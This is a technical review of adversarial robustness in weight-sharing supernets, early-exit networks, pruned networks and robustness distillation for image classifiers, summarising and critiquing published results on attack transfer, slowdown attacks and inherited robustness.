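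The journal version, *Tiny adversarial multi-objective one-shot neural architecture search* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023), measured how much better sub-networks did when retrained from scratch than when fine-tuned from their inherited weights. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, the gap averaged 8.4, 5.4 and 9.0 points for three supernets. For the third, it ranged from 0.3 to 16.3 points across sub-networks. Variation this large could easily change how the sub-networks rank.

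It's odd that fine-tuning did so badly, since Xie and colleagues say they used the same settings for both. In a plot of the comparison, they describe the weaker networks simply as having inherited weights, so those networks may have had little or no further training. They also trained the supernet in an unusual way, keeping each sampled sub-network for 20 epochs before drawing another. They therefore trained only about 50 sub-networks in 1,000 epochs, whereas Guo and colleagues drew a new one for every batch. With 22 equally likely blocks, a given block in a given layer would be drawn about twice, and roughly one in ten would never be trained. A poor result from such a supernet doesn't mean that weight sharing must work badly.

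Xie and colleagues also built a network by hand from the blocks and widths most common in their ten best sub-networks. It had wide early layers and narrow late ones, much like the robust WideResNets that Huang, Wang and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10 it reached 35.0% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, 3.3 points more than the best network the search found, and on SVHN it was 4.5 points better. The search therefore missed a better architecture in its own space, although Xie and colleagues could still identify useful features from the inherited weights.

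For a developer who plans to retrain, it would be safer to retrain several of the top candidates than to trust the first.

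## 2020–2023: Sub-networks of different depth in early-exit networks

An early-exit network has classifiers at several depths, so it can classify an image before the image has passed through every layer. It is in effect a supernet whose sub-networks differ only in depth. Developers run these sub-networks on the shared weights without retraining, so testing them under attack directly measures the robustness of the shared weights.

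### Exits as sub-networks

Suppose a network consists of seven blocks of layers, each followed by a small classifier. Exit 3 is then a sub-network made of blocks 1 to 3 and the third classifier. Exit 4 reuses the same three blocks and adds a fourth block and its own classifier. (A once-for-all network varies depth differently, by shortening each of its five units.)

The exits interfere with each other in training. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) suggest in their survey, *Dynamic Neural Networks*, that early classifiers make the first layers learn features specialized for an immediate answer and lose general information that later exits need. To reduce this problem, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed MSDNet, presented in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. It computes coarse features from the start and connects early layers directly to later ones.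 *Adaptive AI* (2026), which covers small vision devices, still lists conflicting gradients between exits as a difficulty.

A developer can assign one exit to each device, so that a slow camera always stops at exit 1 and a server always runs all seven blocks. Each device then runs every image through the same fixed sub-network, like one width of a slimmable network.

Alternatively, the network can choose an exit for each image, stopping at the first classifier whose confidence reaches a threshold. A developer can set the thresholds using held-out images. With three exits and 3,000 images, the developer might want 2,000 to leave at exit 1, 500 at exit 2 and 500 at exit 3. The threshold for exit 1 is the 2,000th-highest confidence there, and the threshold for exit 2 is the 500th-highest among the remaining images. If leaving at exits 1, 2 and 3 took 1, 2 and 3 units of computation, the average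 would be 1.5 units per image instead of 3.

An attacker has to fool one known classifier when the exit is fixed, but when the exit depends on the network's confidence, the attacker has to fool whichever classifier the altered image exits at.

### Attacking several exits at once

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, adversarially trained networks that choose an exit by confidence. They added six early exits to ResNet-38 and two to MobileNetV2, which increased the full computation by less than 2%. They defined three kinds of attack:

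- A single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit.
- An average attack raises the mean loss over all exits.
- A max-average attack runs a single attack on each exit in turn and keeps the resulting image with the highest mean loss over all exits.

Suppose, hypothetically, that attacking only exit 1 of a three-exit network produces losses of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8 at the three exits, a mean of 1.6. Attacking only exit 2 produces a mean of 1.9, and attacking only exit 3 produces 1.8. The max-average attack keeps the image made by attacking exit 2 because it has the highest mean. An average attack maximizes the mean directly, so with a perfect search it would reach at least 1.9.

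During training, the program feeds each clean image x and its attacked version x′ to every exit and minimizes

$$\sum_{i} w_i\left[L(f_i(x), y) + L(f_i(x'), y)\right]$$

where fᵢ is the output at exit i and the weight wᵢ is larger for later exits. Hu and colleagues trained one version of each network on single attacks against the final exit, one on average attacks and one on max-average attacks. The max-average version needs a separate PGD run for every exit, seven in all for ResNet-38.

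They tested each version with all the single attacks, the average attack and the max-average attack, and took the lowest accuracy as the worst case. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with PGD-10 in training, PGD-20 in testing and the usual limit of 8/255. Computation is in millions of operations per image.

| Network and training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Worst-case robust accuracy (%) | Computation |
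|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 without early exits | 83.62 | 42.29 | 79.42 |
| With exits, final exit attacked | 83.74 | 5.58 | 48.27 |
| With exits, average attack | 82.42 | 40.53 | 56.90 |
| With exits, max-average attack | 83.79 | 43.32 | 57.81 |
| MobileNetV2 without early exits | 84.42 | 46.92 | 86.91 |
| With exits, final exit attacked | 85.28 | 35.20 | 52.81 |
| With exits, average attack | 82.14 | 45.93 | 58.23 |
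| With exits, max-average attack | 84.91 | 46.99 | 60.84 |

The 5.58% figure is the most important one for supernets. That ResNet-38 scored 42.74% when the attack targeted its final exit, but it misclassified almost every image when the attack targeted its second exit. Its early exits had trained on attacked images, but only ones from attacks on the final exit. Adversarial training of the full network therefore doesn't automatically protect its sub-networks, even when they train on the same attacked images. This supports computing a new attack at every width, as OATS does.

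Training on max-average attacks removed the weakness. The network with exits then roughly matched the original in clean and robust accuracy, with 27% less computation for ResNet-38 and 30% less for MobileNetV2. The gains in robust accuracy that Hu and colleagues describe as an improvement over the original are only 1.03 and 0.07 points, and the smaller gain is well within the variation that Wu and colleagues saw between repeated runs.

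The worst-case accuracy also overstates the robustness of the network with exits, because it is the lowest accuracy under any single attack on the whole test set. Suppose one attack fools the network on images A and B out of ten, and another fools it on C and D. Each attack alone leaves 80% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image leaves 60%. Hu and colleagues also did not try an attack that deliberately steers an image towards a weak exit.

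They also compared their ResNet-38 with smaller networks that they had pruned and then adversarially trained. At about 49 million operations per image, the early-exit network's robustness was more than two points higher. Its advantage over ATMC, a method that optimizes compression and robustness together, was only 0.3 points at similar computation. The compressed networks resemble dedicated networks because they share no weights with other sizes. But the comparison doesn't measure the effect of sharing, because the early-exit network can still run all its layers on a hard image.

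None of these results shows how robust an early exit is when used alone. The max-average ResNet-38 scored 69.71% under a single attack on exit 1, but many of the attacked images probably went on to later exits that classified them correctly. A camera that always stopped at exit 1 could score much lower.

### Why attacks pass from one exit to another

Two exits share all the blocks up to the shallower one. Let h be the output of these shared blocks, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the pixels. The gradients that attacks on exits i and j follow are

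$$\nabla_x L_i = J^{\top}\nabla_h L_i, \qquad \nabla_x L_j = J^{\top}\nabla_h L_j$$

The matrix J is the same in both exits' gradients. A pixel change that hardly affects h is therefore useless against either exit, while one that the shared blocks amplify may be useful against both. The gradients still differ because each exit has its own sensitivity to h, so sharing blocks makes it easier for an attack to transfer between exits but doesn't guarantee that it will.

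*NEO-KD* (2023) measures this transfer in detail. The researchers trained a seven-exit MSDNet with max-average attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They took test images that every exit classified correctly, ran PGD-50 against each exit in turn, and recorded how often the resulting images fooled each of the other exits.

An attack on exit 1 fooled exit 1 on 81.6% of the images, exit 2 on 29.4% and exit 7 on 12.9%. An attack on exit 6 fooled exit 7 on 41.7%. Attacks were therefore much less effective on other exits than on the one they targeted, and they generally transferred best between neighbouring exits, which share the most layers. However, neighbouring exits are also similar in depth, and the study included no comparison with separately trained networks of the same depths, so it can't show how much of the transfer comes from sharing layers.

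### Distillation between exits

The study's training method, also called NEO-KD, adds two distillation losses to the objective of Hu and colleagues. Both losses use outputs on clean images as targets for attacked images.

Neighbour distillation trains each exit to match the average clean output of itself and the exits on either side of it, so each exit has a somewhat different teacher. Orthogonal distillation gives each exit a separate set of wrong classes, reassigned at random every epoch. With 100 classes and seven exits, each exit keeps the correct class and 14 wrong ones, and the probabilities of these 15 classes are rescaled to add up to 1. This is meant to make an image altered to resemble one wrong class at exit 3 less likely to be mistaken for that class at exit 4.

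The table gives robust accuracy at individual exits under an average attack with PGD-50. The perturbation limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. "Last exit as teacher" means every exit learns from the last one, and "last exit only" means the last exit's output on clean images is the training target for its own output on attacked images.

| Distillation | CIFAR-10, exit 1 (%) | Exit 2 (%) | Exit 3 (%) | ImageNet, exit 1 (%) | Exit 3 (%) | Exit 5 (%) |
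|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.00 | 41.42 | 40.70 | 18.20 | 28.24 | 28.50 |
| Last exit as teacher | 39.36 | 41.39 | 38.39 | 19.04 | 26.45 | 22.17 |
| Last exit only | 39.37 | 41.98 | 43.53 | 17.56 | 27.98 | 25.83 |
| NEO-KD | 41.67 | 45.38 | 45.54 | 22.42 | 31.77 | 34.30 |

NEO-KD beat the best alternative at every exit shown, by 2.0 to 5.8 points. Its advantage was smaller under max-average attacks, which were weaker than average attacks in these tests. Under these weaker attacks on CIFAR-100, NEO-KD averaged 28.96% over the seven exits, against 27.12% without distillation. The researchers chose the strengths of the two losses by comparing 13 settings on test accuracy under attack, which favours their method slightly.

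When the exit was chosen by confidence, the final prediction combined the predictions of that exit and all earlier ones. NEO-KD reached 41.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10.59 million operations per image. To reach the same accuracy, the network without distillation needed 20.46 million, and the one that distilled only at the last exit needed about 14 million. For a fixed exit, the table is more informative, but its figures are probably too high, because the average attack targets all the exits, whereas an attacker who knows that a device always uses exit 1 would attack that exit alone.

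In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the orthogonal distillation loss improved average robust accuracy only when combined with the neighbour distillation loss. Accuracy was 40.04% without distillation, and orthogonal distillation alone lowered it to 39.01%. Neighbour distillation alone gave 40.97%, and adding orthogonal distillation raised this to 44.20%.

A further ablation is harder to interpret. Accuracy is 44.20% when teachers are averaged over neighbouring exits and 40.06% when they are averaged over all exits. In a three-exit network, the middle exit should have the same teacher in both cases, because its neighbourhood includes every exit, yet its accuracy differs by nearly four points. The 44.20% is also the result for the full method, which includes orthogonal distillation. If the all-exit version omitted orthogonal distillation, the fair comparison would be with the 40.97% for neighbour distillation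 alone, which is less than a point higher.

The study attributes NEO-KD's robustness partly to reduced transfer between exits, but its transfer measurements suggest another explanation. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-100, averaged over all seven exits.

| Distillation | Attack on the same exit (%) | Attack on another exit (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 23.7 | 0.31 |
| Last exit as teacher | 74.6 | 33.4 | 0.45 |
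| Neighbour distillation only | 65.1 | 22.8 | 0.35 |
| NEO-KD | 60.8 | 20.1 | 0.33 |

Compared with training without distillation, NEO-KD lowered the success rate of direct attacks by 16.4 points and that of transferred attacks by 3.6 points. The ratio of transferred to direct success didn't fall, so NEO-KD seems mainly to have made each exit harder to fool, which in turn reduced transfer. Each row includes only the images that its network classified correctly at every exit, so small differences between rows aren't reliable.

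Altered images transfer more between exits when the last exit teaches all the others. This is more worrying for supernets, because in-place distillation and progressive shrinking also use the largest network to teach the smaller ones, and so may make a supernet's sub-networks vulnerable to the same altered images. Progressive robustness distillation, which also varies depth, raises a similar concern.

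The study's AutoAttack test isn't a useful check. AutoAttack is supposed to be stricter than PGD-100, but NEO-KD's average robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much higher under AutoAttack (39.35%) than under PGD-100 (22.82%). This is probably because the researchers counted an AutoAttack image as successful only if it misled all seven exits at once. NEO-KD's results under AutoAttack are also identical at every exit to its results under another attack, which suggests a reporting error. The PGD-100 test is more informative, and NEO-KD still outperforms training without distillation on it, 22.82% to 18.05%.

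### When the small sub-network is public

A developer may put a small sub-network on phones, where an attacker can extract its weights, and keep a larger one on a server. The attacker can then use the small sub-network to compute altered images and send them to the server.

Measurements on the seven-exit network suggest that keeping the larger network private helps, but much less when the public one is nearly as deep. Without distillation, an attacker who had only exit 1 would fool exit 7 on 12.9% of the images, compared with 41.7% for an attacker who had only exit 6 and 80.0% for one who had exit 7 itself. Using the last exit as teacher raised the figures for exits 1 and 6 to 19.5% and 63.3%, while NEO-KD lowered them to 10.1% and 35.7%.

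A capable attacker could probably do better than these figures by distorting the output of the shared blocks as well as the public classifier's answer. The attacker could also add new layers to the public ones and train them to imitate the server's answers. A smaller sub-network can't be kept secret from someone who has the larger network, since anyone with the full weights of a slimmable network can cut out the half-width sub-network and attack it directly.

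Width-based supernets may behave differently, because a narrow sub-network shares part of every layer with the wider ones instead of all of the early layers. The OATS and FLOAT studies didn't test whether attacks transfer between widths. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) offers some reassuring evidence, since attacks transferred poorly between sub-networks that kept different fractions of the weights in one randomly initialized ResNet-18. But these sub-networks came from a search through untrained weights, so the result may not carry over to jointly trained widths. A developer who plans to publish one width should test the others against adversarial images computed on it.

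### Transfer between dynamic and static networks

Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, studied attackers who have none of the target's weights and don't know whether it has early exits. They call a network with early exits dynamic and an ordinary one static. They sent images to a target network, trained a separate surrogate on its outputs, and attacked the surrogate. The networks were versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet with ordinary rather than adversarial training.

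On average, attacks transferred better from dynamic surrogates to static targets than from static surrogates to dynamic targets. Haque and Yang suggest that dynamic networks use fewer parameters and so leave less room for adversarial examples, but they didn't test this explanation. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of early exits, because every pairing except MobileNet's used different architectures for the surrogate and target. For example, one pairing used a static ResNet-56 to attack a dynamic VGG-16, and its reverse used a dynamic VGG-16 to attack a static ResNet-56, so the architectures switched roles along with the exits.

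In an experiment closer to weight sharing, Haque and Yang attacked the final output of a static network and checked the exits of its dynamic version. The first exit's answer changed for more than 77% of the altered images. In the adversarially trained MSDNet, an attack on exit 7 fooled exit 1 on only 16.4% of the images. Adversarial training probably explains much of this difference, since Mądry and colleagues found that it reduces transfer between separately trained networks. But the architectures also differ, and Haque and Yang don't mention excluding images that the first exit misclassified before the attack.

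They also designed an attack that changes the answer at every early exit while leaving the final answer unchanged. It succeeded on at least 81% of images in four of six combinations of network and dataset, and on 35% and 11% in the other two, both on CIFAR-10. The attack penalized the size of the change to the image rather than capping it at a fixed limit such as 8/255, so these rates aren't comparable with PGD results. At least in ordinary networks, the full network can classify an image correctly while its smaller sub-networks get it wrong.

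### Attacks on computation

Choosing exits by confidence also lets an attacker waste computation. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, altered images so that every exit gave nearly equal probability to all classes, which kept confidence too low for the network to stop early. They measured efficacy, a score near 1 if most images leave very early and 0 if none do. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01. Adversarial training with PGD-10 raised efficacy under attack only to about 0.33 and lowered it on clean images to 0.61. Training on the slowdown images raised efficacy under attack to 0.44, but robust accuracy under an average PGD attack was only 14%. Among defenses other than adversarial training, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes cleaning the inputs as comparatively effective for early-exit language models, and *GateDrain*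 (2026) proposes capping the work that a device can pass to the cloud. A fixed sub-network isn't exposed to this attack, because it runs the same layers for every image.

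## 2022–2025: Cutting sub-networks from networks not trained for it

In an early-exit network, every exit takes part in training. In the strictest form of inheritance, by contrast, a developer would adversarially train only the full network, and a smaller network cut from it would be robust without further training. The limited evidence from 2022 to 2025 suggests that simple cuts don't produce robust sub-networks. A search can find much more robust sub-networks among the same weights than these cuts do, but it uses attacked images.

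### Weak sub-networks in an ordinary network

In *Improving Robustness by Enhancing Weak Subnets*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2022) sampled 1,000 random sub-networks from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each kept about 70% of the paths through every block and 70% of the channels in every layer. More than half had a clean accuracy below 20%, and accuracy was lower still on images with random noise or adversarial changes.

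The full ResNet-50 was trained without adversarial examples, so it had little robustness for the sub-networks to inherit. The sub-networks also failed on clean images, much as an ordinary MobileNet v1 did at small widths in Yu and Huang's tests. This result is therefore not evidence about whether sub-networks inherit robustness.

The cut was also harsher than a width factor of 0.7 because it kept random channels instead of a fixed set. A residual block has only two paths, a group of convolutions and a shortcut around them. 70% of two is 1.4, so many blocks probably lost one path entirely.

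Guo and colleagues suspected that weak sub-networks contribute to the weakness of the full network. Their training method, enhancing weak subnets (EWS), alternates between finding such sub-networks and improving them:

1. A small controller network generates sub-networks by choosing paths and channels block by block.
2. Once every ten training steps, the training program measures the accuracy of several of these sub-networks and adjusts the controller to generate less accurate ones.
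3. At every step, the program draws one sub-network from the controller and updates the weights to lower

$$L(M(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\alpha(x), M(x)\right)$$

Here M is the full network, α is the weak sub-network, and λ is normally 1. The second term pulls the sub-network's output towards the full network's, as in-place distillation does. For adversarial training, the program runs PGD against the full network, uses the attacked images in both terms, and searches for sub-networks that do badly on those images. Training takes about 3% longer.

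On CIFAR-10, EWS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.64 to 1.17 points across 15 combinations of architecture and adversarial training method. For example, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training improved from 47.04% to 48.16%. Each gain is close to the variation that Wu and colleagues saw between repeated runs, but gains in all 15 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance.

EWS also made networks more robust to image corruptions such as noise, blur and pixelation. With AugMix, a data augmentation method, it cut a ResNet-50's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 13.57% to 10.80%. With standard augmentation, error fell from 26.46% to 24.94%. Distilling into random sub-networks instead lowered it only to 25.81%, so more than half of the gain came from targeting weak ones. Supernet training usually samples sub-networks at random, and it might also benefit from concentrating on the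 weakest.

However, EWS is meant to strengthen the full network, and the AutoAttack figures are all for the full network, so they don't show whether a sub-network would be robust on its own. It may not be, because the sub-networks train on adversarial images computed against the full network. In Hu and colleagues' ResNet-38, early exits trained on attacks against the final exit had almost no resistance to a direct attack.

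### From a robust part to a robust whole

Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, asked when robust early layers make the rest of a network robust. They call the first j layers semirobust if some function of those layers' output could still predict the label under attack. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the condition is

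$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot G_j\left(F^{(j)}(x+\delta)\right)\right] \ge \gamma_j$$

where F⁽ʲ⁾ is the first j layers, δ is the most damaging allowed change, and γ measures how well the prediction agrees with the label. The function G resembles the classifier at an early exit, except that it only has to exist.

Under this definition, if the full network is robust, every group of its early layers is semirobust, because G can be all the remaining layers. This doesn't help a device that runs only the early layers, which would still need its own classifier, and nothing guarantees that a small one would be robust.

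The main theorem runs in the opposite direction, from part to whole. If the early layers are semirobust, so are the later ones, provided that each later layer j meets these conditions on attacked images:

- For images of the same class, the outputs of layers j−1 and j have at least a set amount of mutual information, meaning that one output reduces uncertainty about the other.
- The joint probability of the two outputs, divided by the product of their separate probabilities, averages at most a constant U.
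- The prediction from layer j agrees with the label better than the prediction from layer j−1 does, by at least 1 + U on average.

The theorem relies heavily on its last condition, which requires predictions under attack to improve at every later layer. This is close to assuming the conclusion. The condition is also very demanding, because the average ratio in the second condition is never below 1, so agreement must rise by at least 2 at each layer. If the predictions are just the labels +1 and −1, agreement can rise by 2 only if the predictions go from always wrong to always right in a single layer. The theorem therefore needs predictions that are scores with a wider range. It also gives only an upper limit for the γ of the later layers, so it doesn't establish how robust they will be.

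Craig and colleagues trained each network normally, saved its weights, and then trained it adversarially. Next, they put the saved, non-robust weights back into the last 4 or 12 layers and fine-tuned those layers on attacked images, keeping the robust early layers frozen. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Dataset | Later layers replaced | Fully robust network (%) | After replacement (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
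|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 39.45 | 32.12 | 39.57 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 39.45 | 16.60 | 40.13 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 17.38 | 14.65 | 18.40 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 12 | 17.38 | 1.16 | 17.90 |
| WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 41.66 | 33.85 | 41.76 |
| WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 41.66 | 28.32 | 43.29 |
| WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 20.32 | 4.68 | 21.34 |
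| WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 12 | 20.32 | 0.07 | 21.50 |

Robust early layers alone were not enough to preserve robustness. Fine-tuning recovered the lost robustness within about eight epochs on average, and sometimes within one. But the fully robust networks were a weak baseline. The ResNet-18 scored 39.45% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.04% for a similar network that Guo and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training.

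Mutual information didn't explain the difference either, because the ordinary later layers often had about as much of it as the fine-tuned ones despite being much less robust. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture the whole dependency between layers. For someone building a supernet, the most useful finding is that later layers need little adversarial training once the early ones are robust. But all these networks keep their full depth, so the results don't show what happens when layers are removed.

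### Removing weights from a robust network

Adversarial pruning removes weights from a network while trying to preserve its robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 such methods, of which 15 prune after training. Almost all of those 15 then fine-tune the remaining weights, usually with more adversarial training, so their final accuracies don't isolate inherited robustness. (The same goes for the pruned FLOAT networks, which lose their weights during training.)

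Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tested pruned networks both before and after fine-tuning. They used two existing methods, HARP and HYDRA, which work as follows:

1. Train the full network adversarially, in this case with TRADES.
2. Freeze its weights and give each one an importance score, initially in proportion to its size.
3. For each batch, keep only the weights with the highest scores, attack this pruned network with PGD-10, and adjust the scores to reduce its loss.
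4. After 20 epochs, remove the low-scoring weights.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights for 100 epochs of adversarial training.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack. Before pruning, ResNet-18 scored 49.36% and VGG-16 scored 45.09%.

| Network | Weights removed (%) | HARP before / after fine-tuning (%) | HYDRA before / after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 | 48.88 / 48.86 | 48.56 / 47.55 |
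| ResNet-18 | 90 | 49.42 / 49.47 | 47.41 / 46.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 95 | 49.04 / 48.29 | 45.55 / 42.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 99 | 40.99 / 42.24 | 35.15 / 36.10 |
| VGG-16 | 80 | 41.93 / 45.20 | 40.31 / 44.63 |
| VGG-16 | 90 | 41.69 / 45.53 | 38.12 / 43.07 |
| VGG-16 | 95 | 40.21 / 44.74 | 31.81 / 40.75 |
| VGG-16 | 99 | 24.22 / 41.38 | 20.54 / 33.24 |

HARP could remove 95% of ResNet-18's weights with almost no loss of robustness, without changing the remaining weights. This is the most favourable evidence that a robust network contains much smaller robust ones. VGG-16 lost three to five points at the same levels of pruning and depended much more on fine-tuning.

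But spending 20 epochs choosing weights to resist attacks is itself a form of adversarial training. Piras and colleagues also used the method from *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* to search untrained, randomly initialized weights. The resulting ResNet-18 sub-networks had 33% to 35% robust accuracy. By this rough comparison, starting from robust weights added about 15 points, and the search alone could account for the rest. The trained weights mattered far more for VGG-16, where random weights gave only 11% to 14%, barely above chance.

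The choice of weights can also matter a great deal. The paper's own method, S2AP, changes the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then updates them to lower the loss at that point. This favours selections that still work when the scores change slightly. When HARP removed 99% of VGG-16's weights, S2AP raised robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.22% to 36.41%. Most other gains were under two points, and S2AP did slightly worse in 3 of 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons.

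These methods remove scattered weights, so they don't produce the narrow sub-networks of a supernet. Piras and colleagues also removed whole channels, which is closer to narrowing the network. Cutting computation 4-fold corresponds roughly to a width factor of 0.5, and cutting it 15-fold to slightly more than 0.25. At these two sizes, ResNet-18 scored 49.60% and 48.28% with HARP, and 49.32% and 38.69% with HYDRA. VGG-16 lost more at the smaller size, falling to 37.38% even with HARP.

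The HARP result for ResNet-18 casts further doubt on small capacity as the reason OATS has no quarter-width sub-network, since it shows that a network needing about as little computation can be quite robust. However, HARP learns how much to remove from each layer, while a slimmable network narrows every layer equally, and the HARP figures presumably include fine-tuning. HYDRA doesn't learn a removal rate for each layer, which may explain why it did so much worse at the smaller size.

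Pruning also appears to reduce robustness more on larger images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had 36.82% robust accuracy before pruning. After pruning with HARP and fine-tuning, it had 33.01% with 80% of its weights removed and 24.05% with 90% removed.

### Why easily cut networks may be easier to attack

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that two kinds of structure that make a network easy to cut can also make it vulnerable. A layer has neuron compressibility if a few neurons or filters hold most of the total weight, so a developer can remove the others. It has spectral compressibility if its weight matrix is close to low rank, so a few directions account for most of its effect.

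They measure both by ε, the share of a list's total that lies outside its k largest entries. Suppose six neurons have total weights of 8, 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The two largest hold 16 of the 20, so ε = 0.2 for k = 2. If all six were equal, ε would be 0.67 and the layer would be much harder to prune.

The danger comes from concentrating the same amount of weight in fewer places. A matrix's singular values give how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Take two invented matrices with nearly the same overall size, one with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other with 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36. The first never stretches a change to its input, but the second can nearly double it. An attacker only needs to find that direction. For spectral compressibility, the bound on a layer's largest stretch is

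$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

where h is the layer's width, k is the number of dominant singular values, and β measures how unequal those k values are. ‖W‖_F is the overall size of the weights. At a fixed overall size, the bound rises when fewer directions dominate or when the dominant ones are more unequal.

A similar bound for neuron compressibility limits the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. That sum determines how far the neuron's output can move when an attack changes every pixel a little. The bound is lower when each neuron has only a few large weights. This fits the HARP results, in which removing scattered weights did little harm.

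Multiplying the layer bounds, with a correction for how well strong directions line up from one layer to the next, gives a limit L̂ on how much the network can stretch a change to the image. For a fully connected network with two classes, the average loss under attack is then at most

$$F^{\mathrm{adv}} \le F + \delta\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|_2$$

where F is the clean loss, δ is the size of the attack and C is the final classifier's weights. A higher upper limit doesn't prove that a network is less robust. In a test on small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, the limit was about ten times the real increase in loss, but the two were closely correlated, at 0.947.

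Barsbey and colleagues encouraged compressibility by adding penalties or building networks from low-rank layers. In a transformer fine-tuned on SVHN, the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but accuracy under attacks limited to 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks, including a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at the usual limit. Attacks on compressible networks also aligned with the few dominant directions, as the theory predicts.

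One of their experiments comes close to the strict test of inheritance. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed an increasing share of the filters from every layer, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. A second network, trained with a penalty that encourages compressibility, kept much more of both as they pruned it, but never matched the unpruned first network. When they fine-tuned pruned networks, even adversarially, robust accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy as they pruned more.

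This seems to conflict with HARP's good results from removing channels, but the methods choose channels differently. Barsbey and colleagues found that HARP keeps the largest sums of weights lower than simple pruning does, although it wasn't designed to. They also improved their own pruned networks by removing a similar share of total weight from each layer, instead of the same fraction of filters. Training the largest filters to be more equal in size helped too. A supernet with a single width factor can't use the first remedy, because it removes the same fraction of filters from every layer.

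For supernets, the theory suggests that training a network to be cut is riskier than cutting it. Deleting rows and columns from a matrix can't increase its largest singular value or its largest sum of absolute weights. A narrow sub-network's layers therefore can't amplify a change in their input more than the full network's layers can, unless batch normalization scales up their less variable channels. Halving a channel's variance increases its scaling by a factor of about 1.41.

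Training many widths together might well create neuron compressibility. Every width of a slimmable network uses the innermost channels, so training could concentrate weight there, which would make the full network less robust. An attack that worked through those channels might also transfer between widths. Barsbey and colleagues didn't train several widths together, so both effects remain untested. A researcher could test the first by adversarially training the same full network with and without narrow widths, then comparing robust accuracy and how weight is distributed across channels.

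## 2025: Progressive robustness distillation across width, depth and expansion

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) combined adversarial training with progressive shrinking, the staged method behind once-for-all networks. Their method, progressive robustness distillation (ProARD), trains a supernet whose sub-networks a developer can use without fine-tuning. Unlike the OATS and FLOAT researchers, they compared inherited weights with separately trained networks that need the same computation. The sub-networks they chose performed nearly as well as those networks, and sometimes better. But these sub-networks aren't small, and they give no exact figures for sub-networks small enough for a cheap phone.

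### Learning from a robust teacher

Robustness distillation trains a small student network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher. According to *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), a student can gain much of a teacher's robustness even if it trains only on clean images, but some students remain far less robust than their teachers. To address this, the paper's method, ARD, attacks the student during training and teaches it to give the attacked image the same output that the teacher gives the clean one.

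ProARD uses a later version, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), which Zi, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021). A soft label is a teacher's list of class probabilities. For a photograph of a cat, the correct label puts all the probability on "cat", while a robust teacher might put 70% on "cat", 25% on "dog" and 5% on everything else. With the correct label, the loss keeps falling as the student grows more confident in "cat", but with the soft label it starts to rise once the student is more confident than the teacher.

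RSLAD uses soft labels everywhere and never uses the correct labels when training the student:

$$\min_{\theta_S}\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x),T(x)\right)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right)$$

$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'),T(x)\right)$$

Here S is the student, T is the teacher and θ_S are the student's parameters. The second line is the attack, which finds the allowed change that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's output on the clean image. The first line trains the student to match the teacher on both the clean and the attacked image. Zi and colleagues got the best robustness when attacked images had five times the weight of clean ones (α = 5/6), but equal weights did almost as well.

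They point out that TRADES is already a kind of distillation, with the network's own output on the clean image as the teacher. The table lists each method's target and its CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack.

| Method | Target for the clean image | Target for the attacked image | What the attack maximizes | ResNet-18 (%) | MobileNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | Correct label | Error against the correct label | 45.83 | 46.32 |
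| TRADES | Correct label | Own clean output | Distance from own clean output | 49.23 | 47.17 |
| ARD | Correct label | Teacher's clean output | Error against the correct label | 49.19 | 48.34 |
| RSLAD | Teacher's clean output | Teacher's clean output | Distance from teacher's clean output | 51.49 | 50.17 |

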